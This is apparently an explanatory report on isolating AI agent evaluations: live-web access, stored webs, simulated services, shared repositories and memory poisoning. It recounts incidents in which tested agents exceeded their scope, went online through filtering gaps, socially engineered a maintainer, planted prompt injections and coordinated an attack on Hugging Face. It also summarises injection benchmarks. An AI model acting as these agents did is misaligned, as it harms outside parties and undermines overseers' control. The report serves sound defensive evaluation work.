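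In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, about a fifth of the 43 in which the institute tested it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. No agent broke out of its sandbox, because the institute had left the internet open to all of them.

In the most serious case, an agent under test tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used social engineering, inventing several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files, and tried to plant prompt injections, which are instructions placed where other AI systems might read and follow them. The institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but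 in several cases only the vigilance of individual people had prevented it.

The agents also influenced one another. One posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left there. Later agents found and used them.

This matters for the statistics as well as for safety. Evaluators usually treat repeated runs as independent and start each one in a fresh sandbox so that nothing carries over, but a fresh sandbox doesn't erase a message on GitHub. Once a later agent had used what an earlier one left behind, its result depended partly on the earlier run, and the order of the runs could affect the outcome. The 10 affected runs are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a model would behave like this on its own. AISI says that most of the actions came from one sustained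 line of activity, and that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

Besides open access, a mistake in the task prompt contributed in a number of runs by leading the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. In some other runs, an agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the open internet only for downloads, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It does not know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

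The behaviour began on 25 July 2026, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, which might have caught the activity days earlier.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes, which it described as the first phase of the work, and could resume most of its evaluations.

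Some tests can still use the internet under these changes. The institute already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and planned to add them to its cyber ranges. Under the new policy, staff must justify internet access for each test, whereas cyber tests previously had it by default. If a test with justified access uses an allowlist, the agent could still read anything strangers write on the permitted services.

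CAISI and UK AISI had both given agents internet access partly so that they could download software. A local mirror, a stored copy of the packages that agents are likely to need, would have served much of that purpose. For SWE-bench Verified, the mirror would have to exclude every release published after the fault under test, or it would contain the fix. For a cyber range, the harder problem is predicting which tools an agent will need. If an agent fails because a tool is missing, the test may underestimate what it could do with a normal connection.

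### How a stored web works

A stored web gives the agent local copies of pages, just as a mirror gives it local copies of packages. To collect the pages, the tester can use a crawler, a program that starts from a list of addresses, saves each page and follows its links to save more. The tester can also let agents perform the tasks once on the live web and record every page they request. Each saved page needs a record of its address and collection date, and many also need images, style sheets and scripts to display properly.

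The next step is to build an index, so that the agent can search the collection without reading all of it. A basic index lists, for each word, the pages that contain it. When the office agent searches for a supplier's name and "payment terms", the search tool looks up the pages listed under those words and ranks them. Many systems also compare numerical representations of meaning, so that a page about "invoice deadlines" can match as well. The tool returns titles, addresses and short extracts, much as a live search engine would. If the agent opens a result, the browsing tool fetches the saved page. The agent can use the same commands as on the live web.

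The tester holds every page, so they can search the collection for benchmark answers or suspicious instructions before the run, and afterwards look up exactly what the agent read. Two models tested in different weeks can work from the same pages, which prevents a new page from affecting only the second model, the way Wednesday's invoice did through the live mailbox.

Working offline also prevents adaptive attacks, in which the owner of a live site sees how the agent responds, such as which pages it requests, and changes the wording before its next visit. When the agent reads stored copies, the site owner learns nothing about the run and cannot alter the copies. Any text that an attacker planted before the pages were collected is still there, however, and the agent will read the same version in every run.

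Missing pages are the main technical difficulty. An agent may follow a link that the crawler did not save, or search for something nobody expected. Even if the collection holds 95% of the pages an agent might request, an agent that needs ten pages will find all of them only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), assuming each request has the same independent chance of success. Real requests are not independent, because a crawler tends to save or miss whole sites at once, but long tasks are still more likely than short ones to need a missing page.

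The tester has to decide what the browsing tool does when an agent requests a page that isn't in the saved collection. Returning an error keeps the environment closed but may count against an agent that took a reasonable path. Fetching the page from the live web lets the agent finish the task, but the agent is then no longer offline. The tester could also record the failed request, add the page to the collection after the run and repeat the test for every model. This gives a fair comparison if someone checks the new pages before adding them, but it requires extra runs.

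How the tester collects pages can also favour one model. If the tester recorded the pages one model visited, that model will rarely request a missing page. A model that searches differently will do so more often, and a lower score for it might reflect these gaps in the collection. Recording pages from several models reduces this problem, and counting each model's failed requests shows how much of it remains.

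Saved pages also cannot do everything that live sites do. Saving a supplier's order form preserves its appearance but not the program that processes orders, which runs on the supplier's server. If a test requires the agent to submit the form and receive a confirmation, the tester has to build a working imitation of that program.

### OpenAI's offline environment

The largest known use of a stored web is at OpenAI. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, the company announced stronger containment for training and evaluating its most advanced models, including what it calls an "offline world". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that the models now search and browse a previously saved copy of the web.

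The change followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model got online during a training run. According to *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news site, the agent was tasked with finding information about a person and used a gap in the network filtering to put questions to an outside chatbot. The training job ran for about another two and a half hours after the monitoring system raised an alarm and staff began to investigate. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

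The incident shows that an unwanted outgoing connection can also bring text in. OpenAI would not have chosen or checked any answer from the chatbot, and the agent could have used that answer in its task. Such text can affect the run even if nobody intended to manipulate the agent.

OpenAI keeps frontier training offline mostly to contain the models. It judges that current alignment research, monitoring and internet security are not good enough for online training, and it intends to keep the restriction until it has better safeguards. It also points out that models in development, unlike those it releases to customers, may not have completed their safety training. As a by-product, the restriction protects against hostile web pages, since an agent that cannot reach the live web cannot read what someone has just posted there.

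According to 林, OpenAI uses the offline environment for all reinforcement learning of its frontier models. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The models practise finding information and operating websites, using pages that OpenAI has already saved and indexed. Most evaluations also exclude the live web.

Besides the stored pages and the sandbox, the design uses a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to separate the agent's workspace from the physical machine. Network and cloud controls restrict outgoing traffic and movement between internal systems, and monitoring tools check for unusual activity. If one layer fails, the next may still prevent a connection to the internet.

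OpenAI tested these layers with teams of its own strongest models, including the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. It ran the tests in an isolated copy of the research systems and gave the models source code, settings and information about possible weaknesses. Some tests assumed that an agent already controlled the machine it was running on, and checked whether the outer network would still keep it offline. Testing the network controls separately in this way could reveal flaws that a strong sandbox would otherwise have hidden.

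The models found real flaws, including ways out of the virtual machines and ways to send signals between tasks meant to be separate. Constantin reports that OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects and added monitoring for the hidden signals. The company said the models had found no easy way out that its monitoring would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

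METR, an independent evaluator, also examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, before these improvements. Some of the checks ran only after an agent handed control back to the user, so a long-running agent might go unreviewed for some time. A stored copy of the web reduces reliance on these checks, because an agent that behaves normally has no live page to open. Monitoring still matters for an agent that finds a flaw in the isolation.

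The system is expensive to build and maintain. OpenAI spent hundreds of billions of tokens on the tests alone, and engineers and cloud providers had to reproduce the flaws and confirm the repairs. The stored pages also go out of date. For its models to practise on recent material, the company has to keep collecting new pages, which can contain new hostile text.

OpenAI's environment is not a physically separate network either. The company says it cannot yet fully isolate the environment because it needs outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. The agents have no permission to use these connections, and the network controls have to keep the agents away from them. In terms of the degrees above, OpenAI combines a stored web with restricted routes, on partly connected infrastructure.

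Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. Even an agent that does exactly what the test asks can cause trouble by submitting a form on a live website, because a real organisation may receive the order or enquiry.

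OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI set different limits on live internet access in their tests. The two companies can learn a good deal about their models without live access in most of their own tests. UK AISI accepts some live access where staff can justify it, because it wants to know what a capable attacker could achieve with a model, and such an attacker would be online. This makes it possible for strangers or other agents to write something the tested agent reads.

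### When the model runs somewhere else

Most testers cannot run the leading commercial models on their own machines. Even in a test with no web access, they send each input to the developer's servers and receive the output over the internet. The model service may itself be connected to the internet, in which case "offline" describes only the tester's side of the system.

The cleanest solution is to use an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it locally. In a minimal setup, the harness connects only to an execution server, which runs the agent's commands, and a model server. If both servers are on a network with no external route and nobody else can write to them, the agent reads only what the tester put there and what its own actions produce. For the office agent, the tester could put only the supplier records and the planted ticket on the execution server.

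Cutting the agent off completely works for an open model such as Qwen3-4B, which Boots used, but a result for a small open model is weak evidence about a commercial one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can run their own models inside their own networks, but an outside evaluator usually has to keep one connection open to the model.

That evaluator can still limit the connection. The network controls can let the harness contact only the model service, while blocking all outside access for the agent's own commands. The evaluator should also switch off any search or browsing tools that the provider runs on its own servers. The sandbox's network log would not show a web search by the provider, so the evaluator needs to check the record of tool calls and ask the provider which tools and outside data its service can use during a request.

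## Hermetic: replacing enterprise services that may be compromised

An agent whose only outside connection is to its model can still read text from untrusted sources, because a company's chat server, ticket queue and package registry may all be on the internal network. An attacker who can write to one of these services can reach the agent even when it is disconnected from the web. In a hermetic environment, the tester replaces these services with copies that nobody else can write to.

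### Where the term comes from

Programmers first used "hermetic" in this sense for software builds. A build turns source code into a finished program, but the result also depends on the compilers, libraries and settings on the machine. If the build fetches the latest version of a library from the internet, the same source code can produce different programs on different days. Whoever controls the library can therefore change the program without changing its source code.

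SLSA's *Requirements* comes from an early draft of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a specification for protecting software against tampering. In that draft, a build is hermetic if its developers declare every step, source and dependency beforehand with immutable references, and the steps run without network access. An immutable reference always points to the same content. It normally includes a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the content. Changing even one character of the content changes the hash.

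Having no network is therefore only part of the definition. A disconnected build machine may still use a library that somebody left on its disk, and the build isn't hermetic if nobody declared that library.

The draft treats three related properties as separate requirements. An ephemeral build runs in a container or virtual machine created for that build alone. An isolated build is free of influence from other builds, "whether prior or concurrent". A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit identical output when run again with the same inputs.

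The documentation for Bazel, a build tool, defines "hermetic" differently, to include identical output. Few agent tests could meet that standard, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The definition used here for agents combines the draft's hermetic, ephemeral and isolated requirements. The tester must declare, fix and supply every input, and the run must share nothing with any other run, but the agent need not behave identically each time. The hermetic requirement was postponed from SLSA's first stable version, so the draft is useful mainly for its clear definitions.

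Google engineers Chaitali Narla and Diego Salas had already applied the word to tests in October 2012, when they described a "hermetic server" on the Google Testing Blog as one that works as expected on a single machine with no network connection. Developers let the test configure each connection to another server, and they replace the database with data files or an in-memory version. If the test should not contact a particular server, they replace that server with a stand-in that checks that nothing contacts it.

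Narla and Salas wanted tests that ran quickly and did not fail because a remote server was down. A server that needs nothing from outside also takes in no text from outside, including any from attackers, though attackers were not their concern. They acknowledged that every test has to start the whole system afresh and that the test databases are much smaller than real ones. Both drawbacks apply equally to agent tests.

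For the office agent, the inputs to declare include the task, the tool descriptions, every email and ticket, every package and any saved notes. Bazel's advice for finding undeclared inputs is to run a build in a container that holds only the source code and an explicit list of tools, so that anything missing causes a visible failure. A tester can start the agent's environment in the same way and try each tool. If the ticket tool returns an error, it was relying on an undeclared server. Bazel also warns against builds that write into their own source files, because the next build may then fail. The equivalent in an agent test is a note that the agent saves in one run and reads in the next.

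### The planted ticket on a disconnected network

Suppose the tester puts the office agent on a network with no external route. The model runs locally, and the company's real ticket and mail servers are on the same network. An attacker has taken over the account of an employee in purchasing. The false approval can then reach the accounts desk in six steps:

1. The attacker logs in as the employee and files a ticket saying that finance has approved immediate payment of the supplier's invoice.
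2. The ticket server stores it under the employee's name.
3. The agent, working on its report, requests the open tickets, and the server returns the false one among the others.
4. The harness adds the ticket to the model's input.
5. The model concludes that the payment is due and requests an email to the accounts desk.
6. The mail server delivers the email, and somebody pays the invoice.

None of these steps requires internet access while the agent is running. The attacker could have filed the ticket the day before the tester disconnected the network, or could be an employee using a machine on the network. The network log would show only the agent contacting the ticket server and the mail server, both of which it needs for its work. Checking the author's identity would not help, since the login is valid and the name on the ticket belongs to a real employee.

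The tester then repeats the run with simulated services. The ticket tool connects to a copy of the ticket system that holds only tickets the tester wrote, and the mail tool connects to a copy of the mail system. The attacker can still file the false ticket on the real server, but the attack fails at step 3 because the agent's request goes to the copy, which doesn't contain that ticket. The model therefore never receives the false approval, though it is no better at recognising one.

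To test how the agent handles the ticket, the tester can put it in the copy's starting data. Steps 3 to 5 can then happen as before, but the attack fails at step 6 because the email goes to a simulated mailbox that no accounts desk reads. The scorer can find the email there and count it. The next model gets the same ticket among the same other tickets.

A package registry is harder to replace because its packages have to work. The tester can invent tickets and emails but has to copy real packages, which strangers wrote. Checking a hash can confirm that the agent installed the exact package the tester chose, but not that the package was safe when the tester copied it.

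### How testers build a simulated service

In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they built copies of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. The copies accept requests and return replies and error codes in the same form as the real services.

To check this, the team recorded requests and replies from real accounts and compared the copies' behaviour with them, looking at field names, value types and what each request changed. The five copies together handle 198 kinds of request, and the team wrote 328 tests of whether they match the originals. Through this work, the team found and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services.

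Such details can affect a security result. In Google Drive, for example, a file can inherit sharing permissions from its folder. If a copy of the service leaves this out, an agent that moves a confidential file into a shared folder will appear to have done no harm. Li and colleagues criticise several earlier benchmarks for simplifying their services in this way.

Each service has its own small database, which the tester fills with invented data. ClawsBench mixes the items relevant to the task with a larger number of irrelevant ones, so the agent has to search for what it needs. For the office agent, the tester could write the supplier records, the planted ticket and a few hundred ordinary tickets. Because the data is invented, an agent that sends the whole database to an attacker discloses nothing about a real company.

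Before each task, the software saves a snapshot of every database. After the run, the scorer compares the databases with the snapshot, so it can detect a sent email or a deleted file regardless of what the agent says in its final message. Restoring the snapshot removes everything the agent changed, so the next run starts from the same point.

The tester can also hash each starting database, package and container image, and store the hashes with the results. If a hash differs before the next run, that item has changed. The tester has to compare starting states, since the agent is supposed to alter the databases as it works.

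The passwords and access keys should also be fake. ClawsBench agents work through a terminal, so they can run general commands as well as call the simulated services. If an agent in such a setup found a real access key and had a route to the real service, it could bypass the simulated one. Simulated services therefore also need network controls that block access to the real ones.

Finally, runs must not share state. Each ClawsBench service runs as a separate process, and information passes between services only when the agent transfers it. Restoring a snapshot protects a run from the effects of earlier runs. Simultaneous runs also each need their own set of services, or one agent could read what another has just written.

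### Results from simulated office services

ClawsBench has 44 tasks, of which 20 measure ordinary competence and 24 measure safety. In one safety task, the agent receives an emailed request to share customer data. It has to notice a legal hold mentioned in Slack, check the customer database in Docs and refer the matter to the data's owner instead of sending the data. As with the planted ticket, a message in one service suggests an action, and the information needed to judge that action is elsewhere.

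The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 33 combinations of model, harness and written guidance, using four harnesses. They ran each task five times per combination, which produced 7,224 completed trials. With full guidance, which included five safety rules, agents succeeded in 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of the safety trials.

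The models' success at ordinary tasks did not predict how safely they acted. On OpenClaw, the only harness used with all six models, the five most successful models completed between 53% and 63% of the ordinary tasks. Their rates of unsafe action ranged from 7% to 23% and did not consistently rise or fall with task completion. Newer models have since replaced all six.

The unsafe actions include obeying instructions hidden in a document and complying with an impostor on Slack. They also include mistakes that nobody induced, such as deleting protected emails during a clean-up, so a rate of 33% does not mean that a third of attacks succeeded. An agent that does nothing also counts as safe, so a low rate has to be read alongside the success rate on ordinary tasks.

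*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on attacks and covers far more services. The platform simulates more than 50 environments in 14 fields of work, including copies of Gmail, Slack, PayPal and the customer database Salesforce. The copies reproduce both the screens people see and the interfaces agents use to call each service. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and testers can reset an environment to any saved state.

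The accompanying benchmark contains 6,682 tasks, 3,876 of them attacks. In some attacks, the user is the attacker. In others, as with the office agent, an innocent user makes an ordinary request, but a third party has planted something in a message, a tool description or a set of saved instructions called a skill. A program then checks the environment to see whether the harm occurred, such as money leaving the account.

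Several of the planted messages rely on invented social context. In one case, the attacker adds a fake email thread implying that the user has approved the release of customer data. The agent infers consent and sends the data out. In another, the attacker posts a malicious link in a public Slack channel, then sends a private message, apparently from a colleague, that makes the link seem legitimate and urgent.

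Attacks through planted material succeeded most often against Google's agent framework ADK, at a rate of 55.7%. When the user was the attacker, the highest success rate was 59.6%, against OpenClaw running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent, attacks succeeded in about a quarter of cases.

These rates are much higher than the 0.5% to 8.5% in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, but the two studies counted different things. The competition counted every attempt, including the many that participants abandoned. Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker to refine each attack against a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed the results for quality. Their figures therefore measure how agents fare against attacks that have already been made effective.

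Agents were also more vulnerable in mail, chat and calendar services than in payment, shopping and travel services, where they often ignored planted instructions. An attacker who wants a payment may therefore have more success planting the request in a ticket or an email than in the payment system.

The researchers also found that agents built with ADK or with OpenAI's framework often refused only after carrying out the harmful action, probably because they requested several tool calls at once. A scorer that read only the final reply would have recorded a refusal, even though on a live service the money would already have been gone.

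### When a language model invents the replies

Building faithful copies is laborious. Chen and colleagues report that the platform and its benchmark together took more than 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists over 20 months. It is easier to simulate the services with a language model. The tester describes the tools, and when the agent calls one, the model writes a plausible reply and keeps track of what has changed.

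*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to look for harm that arises when an agent combines several harmless-looking steps. It simulated 30 services with 914 tools, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the replies. In the main example, a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to a client contact. Each tool call is permitted, but the agent ends up sending an internal report outside the company.

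To find such sequences, their system lists what each tool requires before it can run and what it changes. It connects two tools whenever the effect of one can meet a requirement of the other. For instance, creating a document makes it possible to share one. The system then starts from a tool that could cause a particular harm and follows the connections backwards at random to produce a chain of steps. A language model turns the chain into a scenario with an innocent request, which the agent under test attempts.

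Four agents each went through 250 scenarios. Harm the user had neither requested nor authorised occurred in 7.6% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. On average, the agents used 41.5% of the 914 tools, about three times as many as with an earlier method that asked a model to propose the sequences directly.

This breadth makes tests less repeatable. A database-backed ticket system gives the office agent the same list of open tickets in every run, but a language model simulating it may word the list differently, leave a ticket out or add a detail. The agent may then take a different next step, and the model has to invent a new reply to it, so two runs that began identically can soon have little in common. If one agent causes harm and another does not, the tester cannot easily tell whether the agents or the model's replies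 explain the difference.

Jung and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so their results do not show how much outcomes would vary between runs. Chance alone could easily produce the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (49 harmful scenarios against 45). The system also revises its scenarios according to what each agent does, so the four agents may not have faced the same ones. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 (19 against 79) is too large to be ordinary sampling noise, though differences between the scenarios could have contributed.

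A model that writes replies is also an influence channel. If the office agent asks for more information about the disputed approval, the model might invent a confirmation from finance. The agent would then have a good reason to believe the ticket, which would unintentionally make the test easier for the attacker. Replaying recorded replies would keep them the same for one sequence of requests, but another agent will soon make a request that isn't in the recording.

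| | ClawsBench | DTap | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | 5 | More than 50 | 30 |
| What produces the replies | Program code and databases | Program code and databases | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Same reply to the same request in the same state | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Size of the test | 44 tasks, five runs of each per combination | 6,682 tasks | 250 scenarios per agent, one run |
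| What the main rate counts | Safety trials with an unsafe action | Attacks that succeeded | Scenarios that ended in harm |
| Range across agents | 7% to 33% | About 25% to 60% | 7.6% to 31.6% |

An improvised service can reveal a dangerous combination of tools that nobody had thought to test. The tester can then properly build the few services involved and use those to compare agents.

### Influence between agents through a shared package repository

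In all three of these projects, the tester decides what the agent reads. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents supplied one another with text. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work separately, but they used the same internal package repository to install software. The repository did not keep its users' activity apart, and some agents began leaving messages there for others.

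*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, mainly hoping to learn how the evaluation was scored.

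The exchange began when one agent got stuck on its task and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They asked questions, shared results and increasingly gave one another work. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents it recruited often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

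Some assignments went to recruiters, which looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own runs. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to honour its commitment, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that it should keep its word for the sake of fairness and consistency, and apparently went ahead.

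Boots found that an appeal to an earlier agreement could make an agent exceed its permissions. In this exchange, one agent made a similar appeal to another without an experimenter setting it up. But it may not count as social engineering under Boots's definition. The agent really had made the promise. The claim that its task was lost came from a mistaken belief about the scoring, but that belief was common on the board, and the agent applying the pressure probably shared it. False information can spread through a channel and change what agents do even if none of them intends to deceive.

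Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover this. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

Anyone could post under any name, and one agent had impersonated another by accident, so some agents worried about who was writing to them. At least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that two messages came from the same author. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature could show who had sent a "GO" but could not authorise it, because no agent on the board had the right to approve an attack on another company.

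Direct orders account for only part of the participation. The investigators used a language model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
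| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents thus expected the attack to help with a goal they already had. They learned from the messages that the attack was possible and that others were taking part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined.

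Other agents declined to take part. One concluded that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away, and OpenAI quotes two more that called it unethical or said they should not participate. In another case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or object. It dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it as social engineering. The messages could therefore restrain agents as well as draw them in, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

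The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, for much of the reading, and they caution that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the labels for motives.

The 1,200 agents were also unusual. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and those that found the board had usually been given an unsolvable task. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's standard instructions and harness, which could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident shows how far influence can spread through a shared service,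 but its rates do not apply to agents in ordinary use.

### What separate repositories would have changed

After an outage in early July, OpenAI had already replaced the repository once with a fresh instance. This erased the messages agents had been leaving there since May, but less than a day after the tests restarted, agents were communicating through the new instance. The replacement removed the influence of earlier runs, but agents running at the same time still shared a repository. The SLSA draft's definition of isolation covers influence from both earlier and concurrent runs.

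If each run had used its own repository, no other agent could have read a request for help, and agents could not have used the repository to recruit one another, hand out assignments or post a "GO". Discoveries would also have spread less easily. Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face only after one had found a way in and another had confirmed it on the board. METR judges that the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so separate repositories would probably have reduced the harm as well as the number of participants.

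The evaluation's statistics would also have been sounder if its runs had been independent. The results of some runs came to depend on others, as also happened in UK AISI's test.

Removing write access to a single shared repository might not have been enough, because the agents could see traces of one another's package installations even before they began to communicate deliberately. It is safer to give each sandbox its own read-only copy of the package files, with no common server that records requests. This also avoids running tens of thousands of separate servers. If a test is meant to study teamwork, the tester can give each team its own shared set of services, so that agents can exchange messages only with their teammates.

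Separate repositories would not have removed agents' reasons for going beyond their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An agent working alone on an impossible task might still have looked for a way around it.

The repository could also go online to fetch packages, and agents used that ability to get online themselves. Thousands of separate repositories with the same connection would have had the same weakness. Once online, agents could still have communicated through outside services, which the investigators found some had used to exchange files. Preventing this would have required repositories that already held every permitted package and had no outside connection. After the incident, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access, and said it was building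 training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

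## Frozen: fixing the model and the settings that shape its behaviour

Simulated services can give the office agent the same tickets on Monday and on Thursday, but the two runs are not comparable if the model or its standing instructions changed in between.

A frozen model is one whose weights stay unchanged and identifiable. People often confuse this with having a pinned version name, repeatable output or a system in which every part is fixed, but a test can have one of these four properties without the others.

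| Property | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Instructions, settings, memory, the software that runs the model |
| Pinned version name | The release that the provider promises to use | The provider's servers, filters and sampling software |
| Repeatable output | The text the model returns for an identical input | The text it returns if the input changes by one word |
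| Fixed whole system | Everything the tester can set before the run starts | The output, if the model picks words partly at random |

Using one revision of a model throughout, as Boots did, rules out only a change in the weights as the cause of a difference between runs. To rule out other causes, a tester has to keep the whole system fixed and record its configuration.

| Item | What to record | What a change could do |
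|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of the files, or the exact release the provider reports | Alter any behaviour |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Version or hash | Change how the model receives unusual or hidden text |
| Chat template, which marks who wrote each part of the input | Full text | Present a ticket as if it were the user's words |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | Full text | Add or remove a warning about outside text |
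| Decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token | Temperature, cut-offs, length limit, random seed | Make rare actions more or less common |
| Serving software | Version, hardware, numerical precision | Shift close choices between tokens |
| Harness | Version, step limit, handling of long histories | End a run before the agent reaches the ticket |
| Tools | Descriptions and versions | Give the agent a new way to cause harm |
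| Memory | Starting contents, rules for saving and retrieving | Bring back text from an earlier run |
| Judge model, if one grades the runs | Release, instructions, settings | Change the score when the agent has behaved identically |

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) publish a fairly complete record of this kind in *Beyond Instruction Override*. Their benchmark tests five models on 90 cases in which planted text tampers with the task the agent is already doing. They report the name they used to request each model, the temperature, the harness and the 500-message limit. They started every run from a fresh copy of the sandbox, and they name the dated release of Claude Sonnet 4 they used as judge. However, the names for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 include no date or revision, so readers have to trust the hosting company not to change which version those names refer to.

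### What freezing stops

Freezing the model prevents manipulation that works by changing its weights. Suppose a provider keeps training its model on users' conversations and ratings. An attacker could submit many conversations in which an agent pays an invoice on the basis of a ticket, and rate them all highly. The next version of the model might be more likely to act on such tickets, and nothing in its input would show why. If the weights stay fixed, text from one run cannot change the model used in the next.

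Recording a hash of the weights also makes it possible to detect a changed model. If an intruder replaces the model file between Monday and Thursday, or a colleague installs an update without telling the tester, the hashes will differ. As with packages, a matching hash gives no protection if someone corrupted the file before the tester recorded its hash.

Freezing a model doesn't make it more resistant to manipulation by what it reads during a run. If it treats the false approval as genuine on Monday, it is just as likely to do so on Thursday.

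### Memory outside the weights

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next in files or a database outside the model. When a new session starts, the memory software finds notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Text from an old session can therefore reach a model whose weights have not changed.

Suppose the office agent reads the false ticket on Monday and saves a note that finance has approved payments to this supplier. By Thursday, the tester has deleted the ticket and confirmed that the weights match. The agent can still retrieve the note, which now looks like part of its own records rather than a claim from a ticket.

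In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of influence lasts. They joined office, travel, banking and chat tasks into sequences of sessions. Each session began with a fresh context, to which the software added only the new task and any notes it had retrieved. The researchers put the attacker's text in one tool result in the first session and never repeated it. They ran 93 sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna on each of five open-source memory systems.

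With a memory system called Mem0, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 14.5% of runs. With another, A-MEM, the figure was 45.7%. When the researchers used a second model to refine the attacker's text for each memory system, the range rose to 30.1–71.0%. The model and the task sequences were the same throughout, so a tester who records only the model leaves out the memory system, which can triple the result.

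Much of the difference arose after storage. Four of the five systems stored some form of the attacker's text almost every time, but A-MEM retrieved it in 90% of later tasks and a system called Graphiti in only 33%. Agents that acted on a poisoned note also tended to write new notes about what they had done, which spread the instruction to entries the attacker had not altered. Deleting the original note would leave those copies in place.

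Loading about 50 harmless past conversations into the agent's memory before the tasks began weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. In later sessions, the agent never acted on the attacker's text with one system, Letta, but still did so at least once in 45% of runs with another, Memora. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore give a poor estimate of how well the attack would work on an agent that has been in use for months.

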